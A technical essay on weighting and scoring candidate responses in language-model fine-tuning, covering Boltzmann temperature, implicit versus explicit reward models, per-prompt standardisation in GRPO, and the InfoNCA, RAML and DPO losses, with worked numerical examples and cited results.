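Some reward models instead score a response by prompting a language model to say whether it is good and taking the probability of the token "Yes". This score lies between 0 and 1, so exponentiating it at τ = 1 can never favor one response over another by more than about 2.7 to 1. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the odds are only 1.8 to 1. Converting the probabilities to log-odds first gives 21 to 1.

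A judge's ratings on a fixed scale have no natural unit, so they need either a τ fitted to comparisons or conversion to a common scale, such as the standardised score. They are also coarse. A judge rating from 0 to 5 can give only six values, so good answers often tie.

A judge can compare responses in pairs instead. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) shows the judge each pair in both orders, to reduce position bias, and averages each response's scores over its comparisons. With eight candidates, this takes 56 judgments. A version that compares the other seven candidates only with a single pivot response takes 14.

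The averages are not log-odds either, and they depend on which other candidates are in the group. If four candidates have a clear order, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the best averages 1 and the third-best averages 1/3. Adding a fifth, weaker candidate raises the third-best to 1/2 and leaves the best at 1, so the gap between them shrinks although neither candidate has changed. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the judgments would give scores in log-odds and avoid this, though a candidate that wins every comparison would need a limit on its score.

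Checkers usually return 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A single correct answer among eight gets only 28 per cent of the weight at τ = 1, but 95 per cent at τ = 0.2. The gap between 1 and 0 is arbitrary, so the trainer must choose τ according to how much weight wrong answers should keep. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are incorrect, the weights are equal at any τ.

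*GeneralThinker* (2026) scores a candidate's reasoning by the model's own likelihood of the known correct answer. It replaces the candidate's final answer with the correct one and sums the log-probabilities of that answer's tokens. It uses the same answer for every candidate in the group, so differences in answer length don't bias the comparison. At τ = 1, each candidate's weight is proportional to the probability of the correct answer given its reasoning. If the reference model does the scoring, applying these weights to its distribution over reasoning conditions that distribution on ending at the correct answer. The method requires a known answer, and a model can give that answer a high probability even after faulty reasoning.

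### How accurate implicit rewards are

DPO and ordinary reward models fit the same kind of data with the same loss, but their scores may not be equally good. In an early test of DPO, Rafailov and colleagues took models trained to summarise Reddit posts and had them summarise news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the human-written ones 36 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for a model trained with a separate reward model. This result was encouraging, but it measured how well the models wrote, and a model can write well and still rank other responses badly.

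In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately implicit rewards rank responses. They trained implicit and explicit reward models (an explicit one has a separate output for the score) on one preference dataset at a time, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out data from the same source, the two types performed about equally well, and the explicit model was ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On other datasets, it was ahead in over 90 per cent. The implicit rewards lost a modest amount of accuracy, 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most.

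A larger gap appears in the work of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, who also looked for its cause. They trained both types from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same preference pairs. One set of models learned from UltraFeedback and another from RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. The tests covered new examples from the training source, examples that differed mainly in wording, and examples from another domain. To change the wording in UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The percentages of pairs ranked correctly were:

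| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Other maths set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit rewards were almost ten points better on maths and code, so they do not always generalise worse. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. In the reverse transfer, from maths to chat and code, both types scored near chance.

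They attribute the losses to implicit rewards depending more on the exact tokens. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation, a list of numbers that encodes much of a response's meaning. If training raises the score of one answer, it also raises the scores of answers with similar representations. An implicit reward can rise only through the probabilities of particular tokens. Since next-token probabilities sum to one, making "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer takes probability from alternatives such as "Sure", even though the two mean the same thing.

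In a small experiment, prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. Four preferred responses expressed agreement, and four rejected ones expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2 per cent correctly. This is far below chance, so training had moved the implicit rewards of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

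The supporting mathematics makes strong assumptions. It keeps the hidden representations fixed, and the proof that implicit rewards stay at chance on unseen tokens covers only single-token responses. But the pattern also held in experiments that trained all the parameters on responses of ordinary length.

Another explanation had been that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, which is harder. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit models, but produced no correct routes themselves. This shows that a model can learn to rank answers without learning to write them.

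Two candidates that say the same thing in different words may get very different implicit rewards, and at a low τ the Boltzmann weights then strongly favor one wording. The explicit models also separated responses more clearly. Their average gap on UltraFeedback was 1.01 standard deviations of the scores, against 0.81 for the implicit models.

Updating the implicit reward during training may help. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) trained implicit rewards on the outcomes of conversations, then compared how the implicit reward and the outcome ranked the responses within each group. The Kendall rank correlation settled between 0.5 and 0.75. If there were no ties, the implicit reward ordered 75 to 88 per cent of pairs the same way as the outcome. This is good agreement, but training the implicit reward required the outcome reward.

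### Labelling the model's own responses

Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a DPO model could label its own responses to new prompts and learn from them. If the model's current implicit rewards were both the scores and the predictions in a loss such as InfoNCA, with τ = 1, training would achieve nothing because the target would already equal the prediction. A self-labelling method therefore has to sharpen the model's preferences or change the reference model.

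*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DICE, a method that samples 16 responses to each prompt and scores them by implicit reward. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. DICE then runs another round of DPO on these pairs, with the latest model as the new reference. Picking the extremes ignores the size of the gaps between scores, much as a very low temperature τ does.

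After two rounds, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model rose from 12.7 to 20.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 18.2 to 27.6. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4-Turbo prefers a model's answer to one of its own, and these figures adjust for its bias toward long answers. Prompting the same models to rate their own responses from 0 to 5 raised the scores to only 14.1 and 21.8 per cent. The researchers suspect that these coarse ratings give too little signal when most responses are good.

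DICE needed two corrections to do this well. The first is a penalty for each character in a response, sized to bring the average length difference between preferred and rejected responses close to zero. Without it, the preferred responses averaged 1,031 characters longer. In a single round for Zephyr without the original data, the penalty raised the result from 13.3 to 18.9 per cent. Doubling it cut the average answer from 2,109 to 876 characters and lowered the result to 14.4 per cent. The second correction mixes in the original preference data to keep the model from drifting as it trains on its own errors. A half-and-half mixture worked best for Zephyr.

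The researchers also compared the labels with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 per cent of pairs, a reward model trained on the same data on 62.4 per cent, and one trained on about nine times as much data on 65.6 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the implicit reward's lead over the model trained on more data could be chance. Its lead over the model trained on the same data is harder to dismiss, and goes against the usual advantage of explicit reward models. A plausible reason is that Zephyr's probabilities also supplied the implicit reward, so the responses contained little unfamiliar wording.

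Later that year, Lin and colleagues compared the two types of label in repeated DPO training of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model scored 10.1 per cent on AlpacaEval after its first DPO training. Two more rounds raised the score to 13.9 per cent with labels from an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1 per cent with implicit rewards. Nearly all of the gain from implicit rewards came in the first of these two rounds. Lin and colleagues took their prompts from a different source than the preference data, whereas DICE reused prompts from the original dataset. The two studies' results are compatible if self-labelling works mainly on data similar to what trained the implicit reward, but no experiment has isolated this effect from the other differences between the studies.

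Chen, Liu and colleagues also saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) suggests a general reason, which is that training reinforces any error shared by a model's samples when the reward comes entirely from that model's own outputs. The paper's remedy is to take the reward from a model of a different family.

### What speaks for each source

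When a program can check whether an answer is correct, its result is hard to beat as a score, because the answer's wording and length don't affect it. Most open-ended tasks have no such program. If someone has supplied a known answer for one of these tasks, the likelihood of that answer can add detail.

For open-ended responses, an explicit reward model trained on comparisons is the safest default. It handles rewording better, its scores are already in the right unit, and it stays fixed as the model being trained changes. The main reasons to use a judge are convenience and flexibility, since you can change its criteria with new instructions instead of new preference data. But its ratings need rescaling and must have enough distinct values to separate good answers.

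Implicit rewards suit the narrower case where a DPO-trained model and its reference model are already available, the candidates are the DPO-trained model's own samples, and the prompts resemble those in the preference data. Scoring a candidate then takes one pass through each model and no new training. Even then, a length correction is advisable. A few hundred comparisons from an independent rater would show whether a ready-made reward model ranks the same candidates better.

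## Putting the scores for one prompt on a common scale

A reward model's scores may vary widely among responses to a coding question and only slightly among responses to a request for a poem. A single τ then concentrates the weight on the top-scoring responses to the coding question and spreads it more evenly among the poems, as it did for Kaddour's scores of (100, 0, −100) and (1, 0, −1).

Whether to correct this depends on why the spreads differ. If the poems really are about equally good, their weights should stay nearly equal. If the scorer compresses its scores on poems, the weights understate real differences in quality. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence beyond the scores, such as human comparisons. If raters pick the top-scoring poem about as reliably as the top-scoring program, the scorer is compressing its scores on poems.

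The table compares four treatments at τ = 1. The gaps in the second group follow the same pattern as those in the first but are a tenth of the size.

| Treatment | Scores 8, 7, 5, 2 | Scores 5.8, 5.7, 5.5, 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.70, 0.26, 0.04, 0.002 | 0.31, 0.28, 0.23, 0.17 |
| All scores in the dataset divided by 2 | 0.53, 0.32, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.28, 0.27, 0.24, 0.21 |
| Standardised within the group | 0.50, 0.32, 0.14, 0.04 | 0.50, 0.32, 0.14, 0.04 |
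| Ranks, scaled from 1 to 0 | 0.38, 0.28, 0.20, 0.14 | 0.38, 0.28, 0.20, 0.14 |

Using raw scores preserves their unit, which matters if they come from a Bradley-Terry reward model and the weights should be preference probabilities. Dividing every score in the dataset by the same number c is equivalent to using raw scores at a temperature of cτ. If c is the standard deviation of all the scores, a value of τ carries over more easily from one scorer to another, but the spread of scores for one prompt relative to another doesn't change.

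Some training code recomputes the scale for each batch of prompts. *SeeUPO* (2026) shows that using one scale for the whole batch leaves the optimum of its reinforcement-learning update unchanged, but scales that differ between prompts change it. If τ is fixed, however, recomputing the scale makes the sharpness of the Boltzmann weights vary between batches, which computing c once avoids.

### Standardising sets a temperature for each prompt

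The standardised score is

u_i = (s_i − m)/σ, where σ = √[ Σ (s_j − m)² / K ]

and m is the group's mean. Subtracting the mean leaves the weights unchanged, and dividing by σ gives exp(u_i/τ) the same ratios as exp(s_i/(στ)). Standardising is therefore a choice of temperature, equal to στ in the original score units and different for each prompt.

For the scores 8, 7, 5 and 2, the squared deviations from the mean of 5.5 add up to 21, so σ = √(21/4) = 2.29. Standardised weights at τ = 1 are therefore the same as raw weights at τ = 2.29, or at τ = 0.229 for the narrower group. In the KL problem, this makes the penalty for each nat of departure from the reference model 2.29 score points on one prompt and 0.229 on the other. Standardising adjusts the penalty so that groups with the same pattern of gaps get the same weights, whereas using raw scores keeps the penalty fixed and lets the amount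 of departure vary.

Standardising loses the most information when there are only two candidates. Their scores always become 1 and −1 unless they tie, so the better one gets 88 per cent of the weight whether it leads by a point or a hundredth of a point. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between two scores.

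Libraries differ in how they compute σ. By default, NumPy divides the sum of squared deviations by K, as Kaddour does, but PyTorch divides it by K − 1. In the four-candidate example, PyTorch's default gives 2.65 instead of 2.29, which makes the weights somewhat flatter at the same τ.

### Ranks and quantiles

Ranks discard the sizes of the gaps between scores. A scorer's odd units or a single extreme score can't distort them, but a near-tie counts as much as a wide gap. Ranks within a group of four are also coarse and show only how a candidate compares with the other three.

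*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces a response's score with the probability that the response scores higher than a random response from the reference model to the same prompt, counting a tie as half a win. Estimating this probability from a larger sample of reference responses gives a finer scale. The calibrated score lies between 0 and 1, and any transformation of the raw scores that preserves their order leaves it unchanged. If no two responses tie, the calibrated scores of the reference model's responses are spread uniformly from 0 to 1 for every prompt and any reward model.

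The calibrated score also has a clear unit, because its average over a model's responses is that model's win rate against the reference model, as judged by the scorer. When this score is used in the KL problem, τ is the gain in win rate needed to justify each nat of divergence from the reference model. At τ = 0.1, the resulting policy puts about 63 per cent of its probability on the top tenth of the reference model's responses, for every prompt.

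Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, to test how badly calibrated ordinary scores are. The raw scores differed from the responses' quantiles by 0.22 on average. Applying one fixed transformation to all prompts, such as a square or a square root, left an average error above 0.15, because the distortion varied by prompt. Computing quantiles separately for each prompt reduced the error to 0.02. Ten prompts is a small sample, but the result suggests that differences in the spread of scores between prompts come partly from the reward model.

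Estimating quantiles requires many reference responses per prompt, so the researchers also give a shortcut that needs only the median. For raw scores between 0 and 1, the shortcut raises each score to the power log 0.5 / log(median), which moves the median to 0.5. With a median of 0.8, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.72. Calibrating with the median raised win rates by 8 to 12 per cent over uncalibrated training when each model answered with the best of four samples.

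With pass/fail scores, the gap between correct and incorrect answers depends on how ties are counted. Suppose the reference model succeeds with probability p. If a tie counts as half a win, a correct answer scores 1 − p/2 and an incorrect one (1 − p)/2, so the gap is always 1/2. The paper's formula for estimating the score from samples counts a tie as a full win, so a correct answer scores 1, an incorrect one scores 1 − p, and the gap is only p. On a prompt with a 2 per cent success rate, the gap would be 0.02 instead of 0.5.

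Quantile scores can also bunch together near the top as the trained model improves. Once its candidates all beat 95 per cent of the reference model's responses, their calibrated scores differ by at most 0.05, and at a fixed τ the weights become nearly equal. Drawing the comparison responses from a more recent model would spread the scores out again.

### Group size and pass/fail scores

With pass/fail scores, standardising ties the sharpness of the weights to the group size. Suppose one candidate in K succeeds. The mean is 1/K, and the standard deviation is

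σ = √[ (1/K)(1 − 1/K) ] = √(K − 1)/K

The success has a standardised score of √(K − 1) and each failure −1/√(K − 1). The gap between them is K/√(K − 1), so at τ = 1 the weights favour the success over any one failure by odds of

exp(K/√(K − 1))

If the target also includes the model's old probabilities, as Kaddour's does, this factor multiplies the old odds.

| K | σ | Odds of the success against one failure | Weight of the success | Its weight with raw scores at τ = 1 |
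|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 21 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 62 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.12 | 3,200 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

The growing odds help by keeping a rare success from being lost among many failures. Its total weight hardly changes up to K = 16, whereas raw scores at a fixed τ dilute it. But at K = 64, a lone success gets 98 per cent of the weight, even if the checker accepted it by mistake. If a checker wrongly accepts 1 per cent of incorrect answers, about a third of all groups of 64 incorrect answers will contain exactly one such false success.

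With k successes among K candidates, the gap between the scores of a success and a failure is K/√(k(K − k)). The gap is smallest for an even split, where it equals 2 and the odds favour a success over a failure by 7.4 to 1. The formula is symmetric in successes and failures, so among eight candidates these odds are the same whether there is one success or one failure.

Kaddour points out that larger groups are more likely to contain a success and also produce a sharper target when they do, so a comparison of group sizes mixes the two effects. In his experiment on a small sequence task, the final error fell from 8.9 per cent at K = 4 to 0.36 per cent at K = 64. Raising τ from 1 to about 3.5 at K = 64 would separate the effects by keeping the odds at 10 to 1, as they are at K = 4.

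### Equal and nearly equal scores

When all the scores in a group are equal, σ is zero and the formula can't be used because it divides by σ. Kaddour sets every standardised score to zero in this case, which makes the Boltzmann weights uniform. In his method the target then equals the model's old probabilities, so the group produces no update on the first pass.

Groups in which every answer gets the same verdict are common. If the model succeeds with probability p, all K answers get the same verdict with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K, which for K = 8 is 66 per cent at p = 0.05 but under 1 per cent at p = 0.5. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates an average of 44 per cent for groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with measured success rates. A method called DAPO discards these groups and samples others. But when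 training makes several passes over the same responses, these groups can be useful because they can hold the model near its old probabilities. In one of Kaddour's small experiments, masking them raised the error of a competing method from 6.3 to 29.7 per cent.

Nearly equal scores are a bigger problem. If one of eight candidates scores 0.001 and the others score 0, standardising gives it 21 times the weight of each of the others, just as if it had scored 1. Kaddour acknowledges this weakness but does not resolve it.

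Combining several measures into one score can easily leave only small differences within a group. *EFRame* (2025) describes groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, so only a small bonus for length or format still varies. Standardising then makes that bonus the whole training signal, and training may reward a wrong answer for being short. The researchers therefore use pass/fail scores where they can. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) reports a similar problem with scores for partial solutions, where dividing by tiny standard deviations inflated the standardised values and could degrade performance.

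Many implementations add a small constant to σ to prevent division by zero, as *APO* (Wang, 2025) does for Boltzmann weights. A constant of 0.000001 leaves the odds for the lone score of 0.001 at about 20:1. A constant of 0.1 reduces them to 1.01:1, but it also cuts the odds for a real pass/fail success from 21:1 to 10:1. To suppress negligible differences, the constant has to be about as large as the smallest spread that matters.

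Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) use standardised Boltzmann targets to train image generators and robot controllers in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*. They skip any group whose highest and lowest scores differ by less than a threshold. This removes the worst cases, but standardising still fully inflates the score differences in a group just above the threshold. With a larger constant in the denominator, the inflation is reduced gradually as the scores get closer together.

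### The dispute over dividing by the standard deviation

Most of the evidence on standardising comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO multiplies each response's contribution to the update by its standardised score, without a softmax over the group. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected that dividing by the standard deviation creates a "question-level difficulty bias": it gives extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard, because their scores have small standard deviations. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

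Prompts still count unequally if the division by the standard deviation, σ, is omitted. Bay and Yearick show that, for pass/fail scores, GRPO's update on a prompt equals σ times the difference between the average directions that favour the correct and the incorrect answers. Without the division, the multiplier is σ². In a group of eight responses, the multiplier when one is correct is 66 per cent of its value when four are correct with the division, and 44 per cent without it. *DisCO* (2025) likewise finds that Dr. GRPO weights prompts by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer, and calls this a difficulty bias too.

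That weighting is nevertheless the right one for maximising the average success rate. With the division, GRPO in large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which rises faster when p is near 0 or 1. On Big-Math, this raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. It is therefore fair to call the division a "bias" only if the goal is the average success rate, and someone who cares most about rarely solved problems may prefer it.

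*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies a separate problem that the division doesn't fix, which is that small groups understate the value of success on hard prompts. At a success rate of 5 per cent, a correct answer's standardised score is √(0.95/0.05), or 4.36, when calculated with the true mean and standard deviation. When calculated with the mean and standard deviation of a group of eight, it can't exceed √7, or 2.65.

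Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that dividing by each group's standard deviation adjusts the step size automatically. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that prompts with less score variance have flatter objectives and so tolerate larger steps. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems for 300 steps, it scored about 3 points higher on easier problems and 7 points higher on harder ones with the division than with mean subtraction alone. The difference disappeared for a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems.

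Other experiments point in different directions:

- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. The division lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 0.85 to 0.60 but raised a 3-billion-parameter model's from 0.84 to 0.86.
- *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning models, found no significant difference between dividing by the group's standard deviation, normalising across a minibatch and not normalising.
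- *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques subtitled *Tricks or Traps?*, got better results from subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation.

Some of these comparisons may also reflect step size. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), omitting the division shrinks the multiplier for the only successful response nearly threefold in a group of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. An experiment that omits the division but keeps the same learning rate may therefore also take smaller steps, although optimisers such as Adam cancel much of a uniform change in scale.

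*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) multiplies the centred scores by a fixed factor of 6 to avoid shrinking the steps. On graded scores for open-ended answers, performance improved faster and peaked higher with this method than with dividing by the group's standard deviation. The paper's explanation is that dividing treats scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 the same as 0, 0.5 and 1.

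Dividing by the standard deviation matters little when all groups have similar spreads. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that, in a mixed pass/fail group of up to 16, the standard deviation lies between 0.24 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of about two at most. In Boltzmann weights, the same factor acts inside the exponential, where it makes the difference between odds of 7.4 to 1 and odds of 62 to 1. GRPO experiments that found no difference are therefore weak evidence that standardising is harmless for Boltzmann weights.

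For graded scores, it is better to start with a shared scale and to scale per prompt only when the scorer has been shown to compress the scores on some prompts. For pass/fail scores, it is simpler to keep them at 1 and 0 and choose τ for the group size, because the odds between a success and a failure then stay the same on every prompt.

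## Training on a fixed set of scored responses

The loss function determines how the weights change the model. Its effect is easiest to see on a fixed dataset such as UltraFeedback, where the responses and scores stay the same throughout training. Two losses can use identical weights on the same dataset and still produce different models, because some losses only raise the probabilities of responses, while others also lower some of them.

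### Weighted supervised training

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of example responses. The simplest way to use the weights is to multiply each candidate's log-probability by its Boltzmann weight:

loss = −Σ w_i log π(y_i)

With scores of 8, 7, 5 and 2 and τ = 1, the best response has a weight of 0.70 and the third-best has a weight of 0.04. Existing training code only needs to be changed to multiply each response's loss by its weight.

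*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) connects this kind of training to reinforcement learning through reward-weighted regression, a method from 2007. The connection rests on the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x, which holds for every positive x and is exact at x = 1. Let x be π(y)/ref(y), let s(y) be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and let p be the reference model's success rate. Averaging over the reference model's responses then gives

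success rate of π ≥ p + Σ ref(y) s(y) log[π(y)/ref(y)]

Raising the log-probability of correct responses therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate. The bound loosens as the model moves away from the reference. If training doubles the probability of every correct response, the bound is only 1.69 times the original success rate, and a tenfold increase raises it to only 3.3 times.

Boltzmann weights are never negative, which makes this loss stable. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) argues that methods with negative weights on poor responses can become unstable, because the log-probability of a poor response can fall without limit and the loss falls with it. The paper reports better stability and alignment from a supervised loss with exponential weights.

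The drawback is that the loss never directly lowers the probability of a poor response. If all four candidates are equally bad, each gets a weight of 1/4, and the model learns to imitate all of them. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer half the time and τ is close to zero, so the best policy gives only good answers. A quarter of all groups of two contain only bad answers, and each of these carries the same total weight as any other group. A model that fits this data exactly therefore gives good answers 75 per cent of the time, or 94 per cent with groups of four.

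The model also learns how often each response appears in the data, so it approaches the policy π* only if the candidates come from the reference model and the groups are large.

### Reward-augmented maximum likelihood

*Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) used exponentiated scores to train networks for speech recognition and translation. The datasets gave one correct output per input. Ordinary training raises the probability of that output and treats all others as equally wrong, even if one is a translation with a single wrong word and another is gibberish.

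Reward augmented maximum likelihood (RAML) trains on randomly altered versions of the correct output y*. It draws each output y with probability proportional to exp(r(y, y*)/τ), where r is minus the number of edits separating y from y*. On average, this gives the same gradient as training on every possible output weighted by that probability. RAML is therefore weighted supervised training over all outputs instead of a group of K, and at τ = 0 it becomes ordinary supervised training on y*.

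On TIMIT, a speech recognition benchmark, RAML reduced the error rate from 22.2 to 19.9 per cent. On English-to-French translation, it raised the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 36.5 to 36.9. At the temperature that worked best for speech recognition, almost every training target contained errors.

Norouzi and colleagues also compared RAML with reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied outputs. Both have the same optimum, in which the model π equals the target distribution q. But RAML minimises KL(q ‖ π) and reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ q), so their solutions can differ when the model cannot match q exactly.

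For example, suppose q gives three responses probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and a limited model can produce only two distributions:

| Model's probabilities | KL(q ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

RAML would produce the even distribution, which covers both good responses but gives the bad one a third of the probability. Reinforcement learning would instead produce the concentrated distribution, which avoids the bad response but gives almost no probability to one of the good ones.

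*Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) works out what RAML estimates when an input has several acceptable outputs. Each reference output defines its own target distribution, and with enough data the model learns their average. The paper shows that this average approximates a softmax of the expected reward over the possible reference outputs. The most probable output under that softmax is the one with the highest expected reward, whereas ordinary supervised training favours the output that occurs most often.

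The KL divergence between the softmax of the expected reward and the average that RAML learns is at most 2R/τ when rewards lie between 0 and R. This bound is weak at useful temperatures. For example, it is 5 nats when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.4.

The order of averaging and applying the softmax also matters when several raters score a group. Suppose two raters give A a 6 and B a 5, while a third gives A a 0 and B a 5. At τ = 0.5, computing weights for each rater and then averaging them gives A a weight of 0.59. Averaging the scores first gives A a 4 and B a 5, and A's weight is then 0.12. If the aim is the highest average score, the averaging should come before the softmax.

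In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, RAML improved the measure it used as a reward on all three language tasks. In German-to-English translation, the BLEU score rose from 27.7 to 28.8. The share of outputs that matched the reference exactly fell slightly in translation and grammatical parsing but rose in recognising names. Some loss of exact matches is expected, because RAML gives part of the probability to near misses.

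### InfoNCA

InfoNCA, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the group as a classification problem. Its loss takes four steps to compute:

1. Compute the Boltzmann weights w_i, which serve as soft labels.
2. Compute each candidate's implicit reward, r_i = β log[π(y_i)/ref(y_i)].
3. Apply a softmax to the implicit rewards. This gives the model's predictions q_i.
4. Compute the cross-entropy between labels and predictions, −Σ w_i log q_i.

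Since the weights sum to one, the loss equals

−Σ w_i r_i + log Σ exp(r_j)

The derivative of the loss with respect to r_i is the prediction minus the label, q_i − w_i. A gradient step therefore moves the parameters along the sum of β(w_i − q_i) ∇log π(y_i). This raises a candidate's probability if its label is higher than the prediction and lowers it if the label is lower.

At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every prediction q_i is 1/K. For the scores 8, 7, 5 and 2 with τ = 1, the differences w_i − q_i are 0.45, 0.01, −0.21 and −0.25. Training therefore makes the best response more likely and the two worst less likely, while the second-best has almost no effect yet. If all four scores are equal, every difference is zero, so InfoNCA, unlike weighted supervised training, does not imitate a group of equally bad answers.

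With soft labels, the cross-entropy loss cannot fall below the entropy of the labels. In this example, the loss starts at 1.39 and can fall no lower than 0.73. The paper's claim that the loss reaches 0 at the optimum is true only if all the weight is on one candidate. Subtracting the labels' entropy from the loss gives the KL divergence between labels and predictions, which is 0 at the optimum.

### The product of τ and β

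InfoNCA's loss is lowest when the predictions equal the labels in every group. This happens when each implicit reward equals s_i/τ plus a constant shared by the whole group. Replacing the implicit reward with its definition gives

β log[π(y)/ref(y)] = s(y)/τ + C

and therefore

π(y) ∝ ref(y) exp(s(y)/(τβ))

The trained model's optimum is thus the solution of the KL problem with a penalty of τβ per nat, so halving τ has the same effect on it as halving β. The paper's theorem has exp(s/τ) because it defines the implicit reward without β, but the training code includes β.

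The optimum does not depend on where the candidates came from, as long as the groups cover the possible responses well enough to determine their relative scores. For datasets like UltraFeedback, whose responses come from several models, this is an advantage over weighted supervised training.

Two settings with the same product can still train very differently. Take two candidates whose scores differ by 1, and compare τ = 1 and β = 0.1 with τ = 0.1 and β = 1. In both cases, the optimum requires the difference between the candidates' log-ratios to reach 10 nats. Once it has reached 5 nats, the multiplier β(w − q) for the better candidate is:

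| Setting | At the start | Halfway | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1, β = 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 47% |
| τ = 0.1, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 1% |

With the sharper labels, learning starts about 20 times faster but nearly stops halfway. Settings that share an optimum may therefore produce different models after the same number of training steps.

Chen and colleagues use τ = 0.01 and β = 0.01 by default, which gives a product of 0.0001. At the optimum, a half-point difference in score on the 0-to-10 scale would multiply the odds between two responses by exp(5,000). They trained for one pass over the data and ended at a KL divergence of only 0.47 from the starting model, very far from this optimum. At such settings, the final model depends more on the learning rate and the number of steps than on the formula for the optimum.

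### DPO as a special case

With two candidates and τ close to zero, the higher-scoring one gets a label of 1 and the other a label of 0. InfoNCA's loss then becomes the DPO loss, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). A DPO dataset is thus equivalent to a scored dataset that keeps only which of two responses scored higher.

Discarding the sizes of the score gaps changes the optimum. With soft labels, the loss is minimised when the implicit rewards of two candidates differ by (s_1 − s_2)/τ. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimises it. The loss is then always reduced by making a response scored 8 more probable relative to the other response, without limit, whether the other scored 7.9 or 2. DPO has a finite optimum only when the data contain conflicting labels for the same pair, and most datasets have one label per pair.

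*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) makes this argument for image generators and adds that a single noisy comparison can lower the probability of one of the better images in its group. A loss over the whole group reduces this risk because an image's weight depends on how it compares with all the candidates. But the finite optimum helps only if τβ is large enough for training to get close to it.

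### Why the best response can become less probable

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred response often falls. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. Both rewards start at 0, and moving them to 1 and −1 gives the same loss as moving them to −1 and −3. In the second case, both responses have become less probable, and the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair. InfoNCA has the same weakness with any number of candidates.

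The DPO loss allows the preferred response to become less probable, and this can happen because responses share parameters in a neural network. A step that makes the rejected response less probable can do the same to the preferred one, especially if the two are similar. If every response had its own independent parameter, a DPO step would always make the preferred response more probable.

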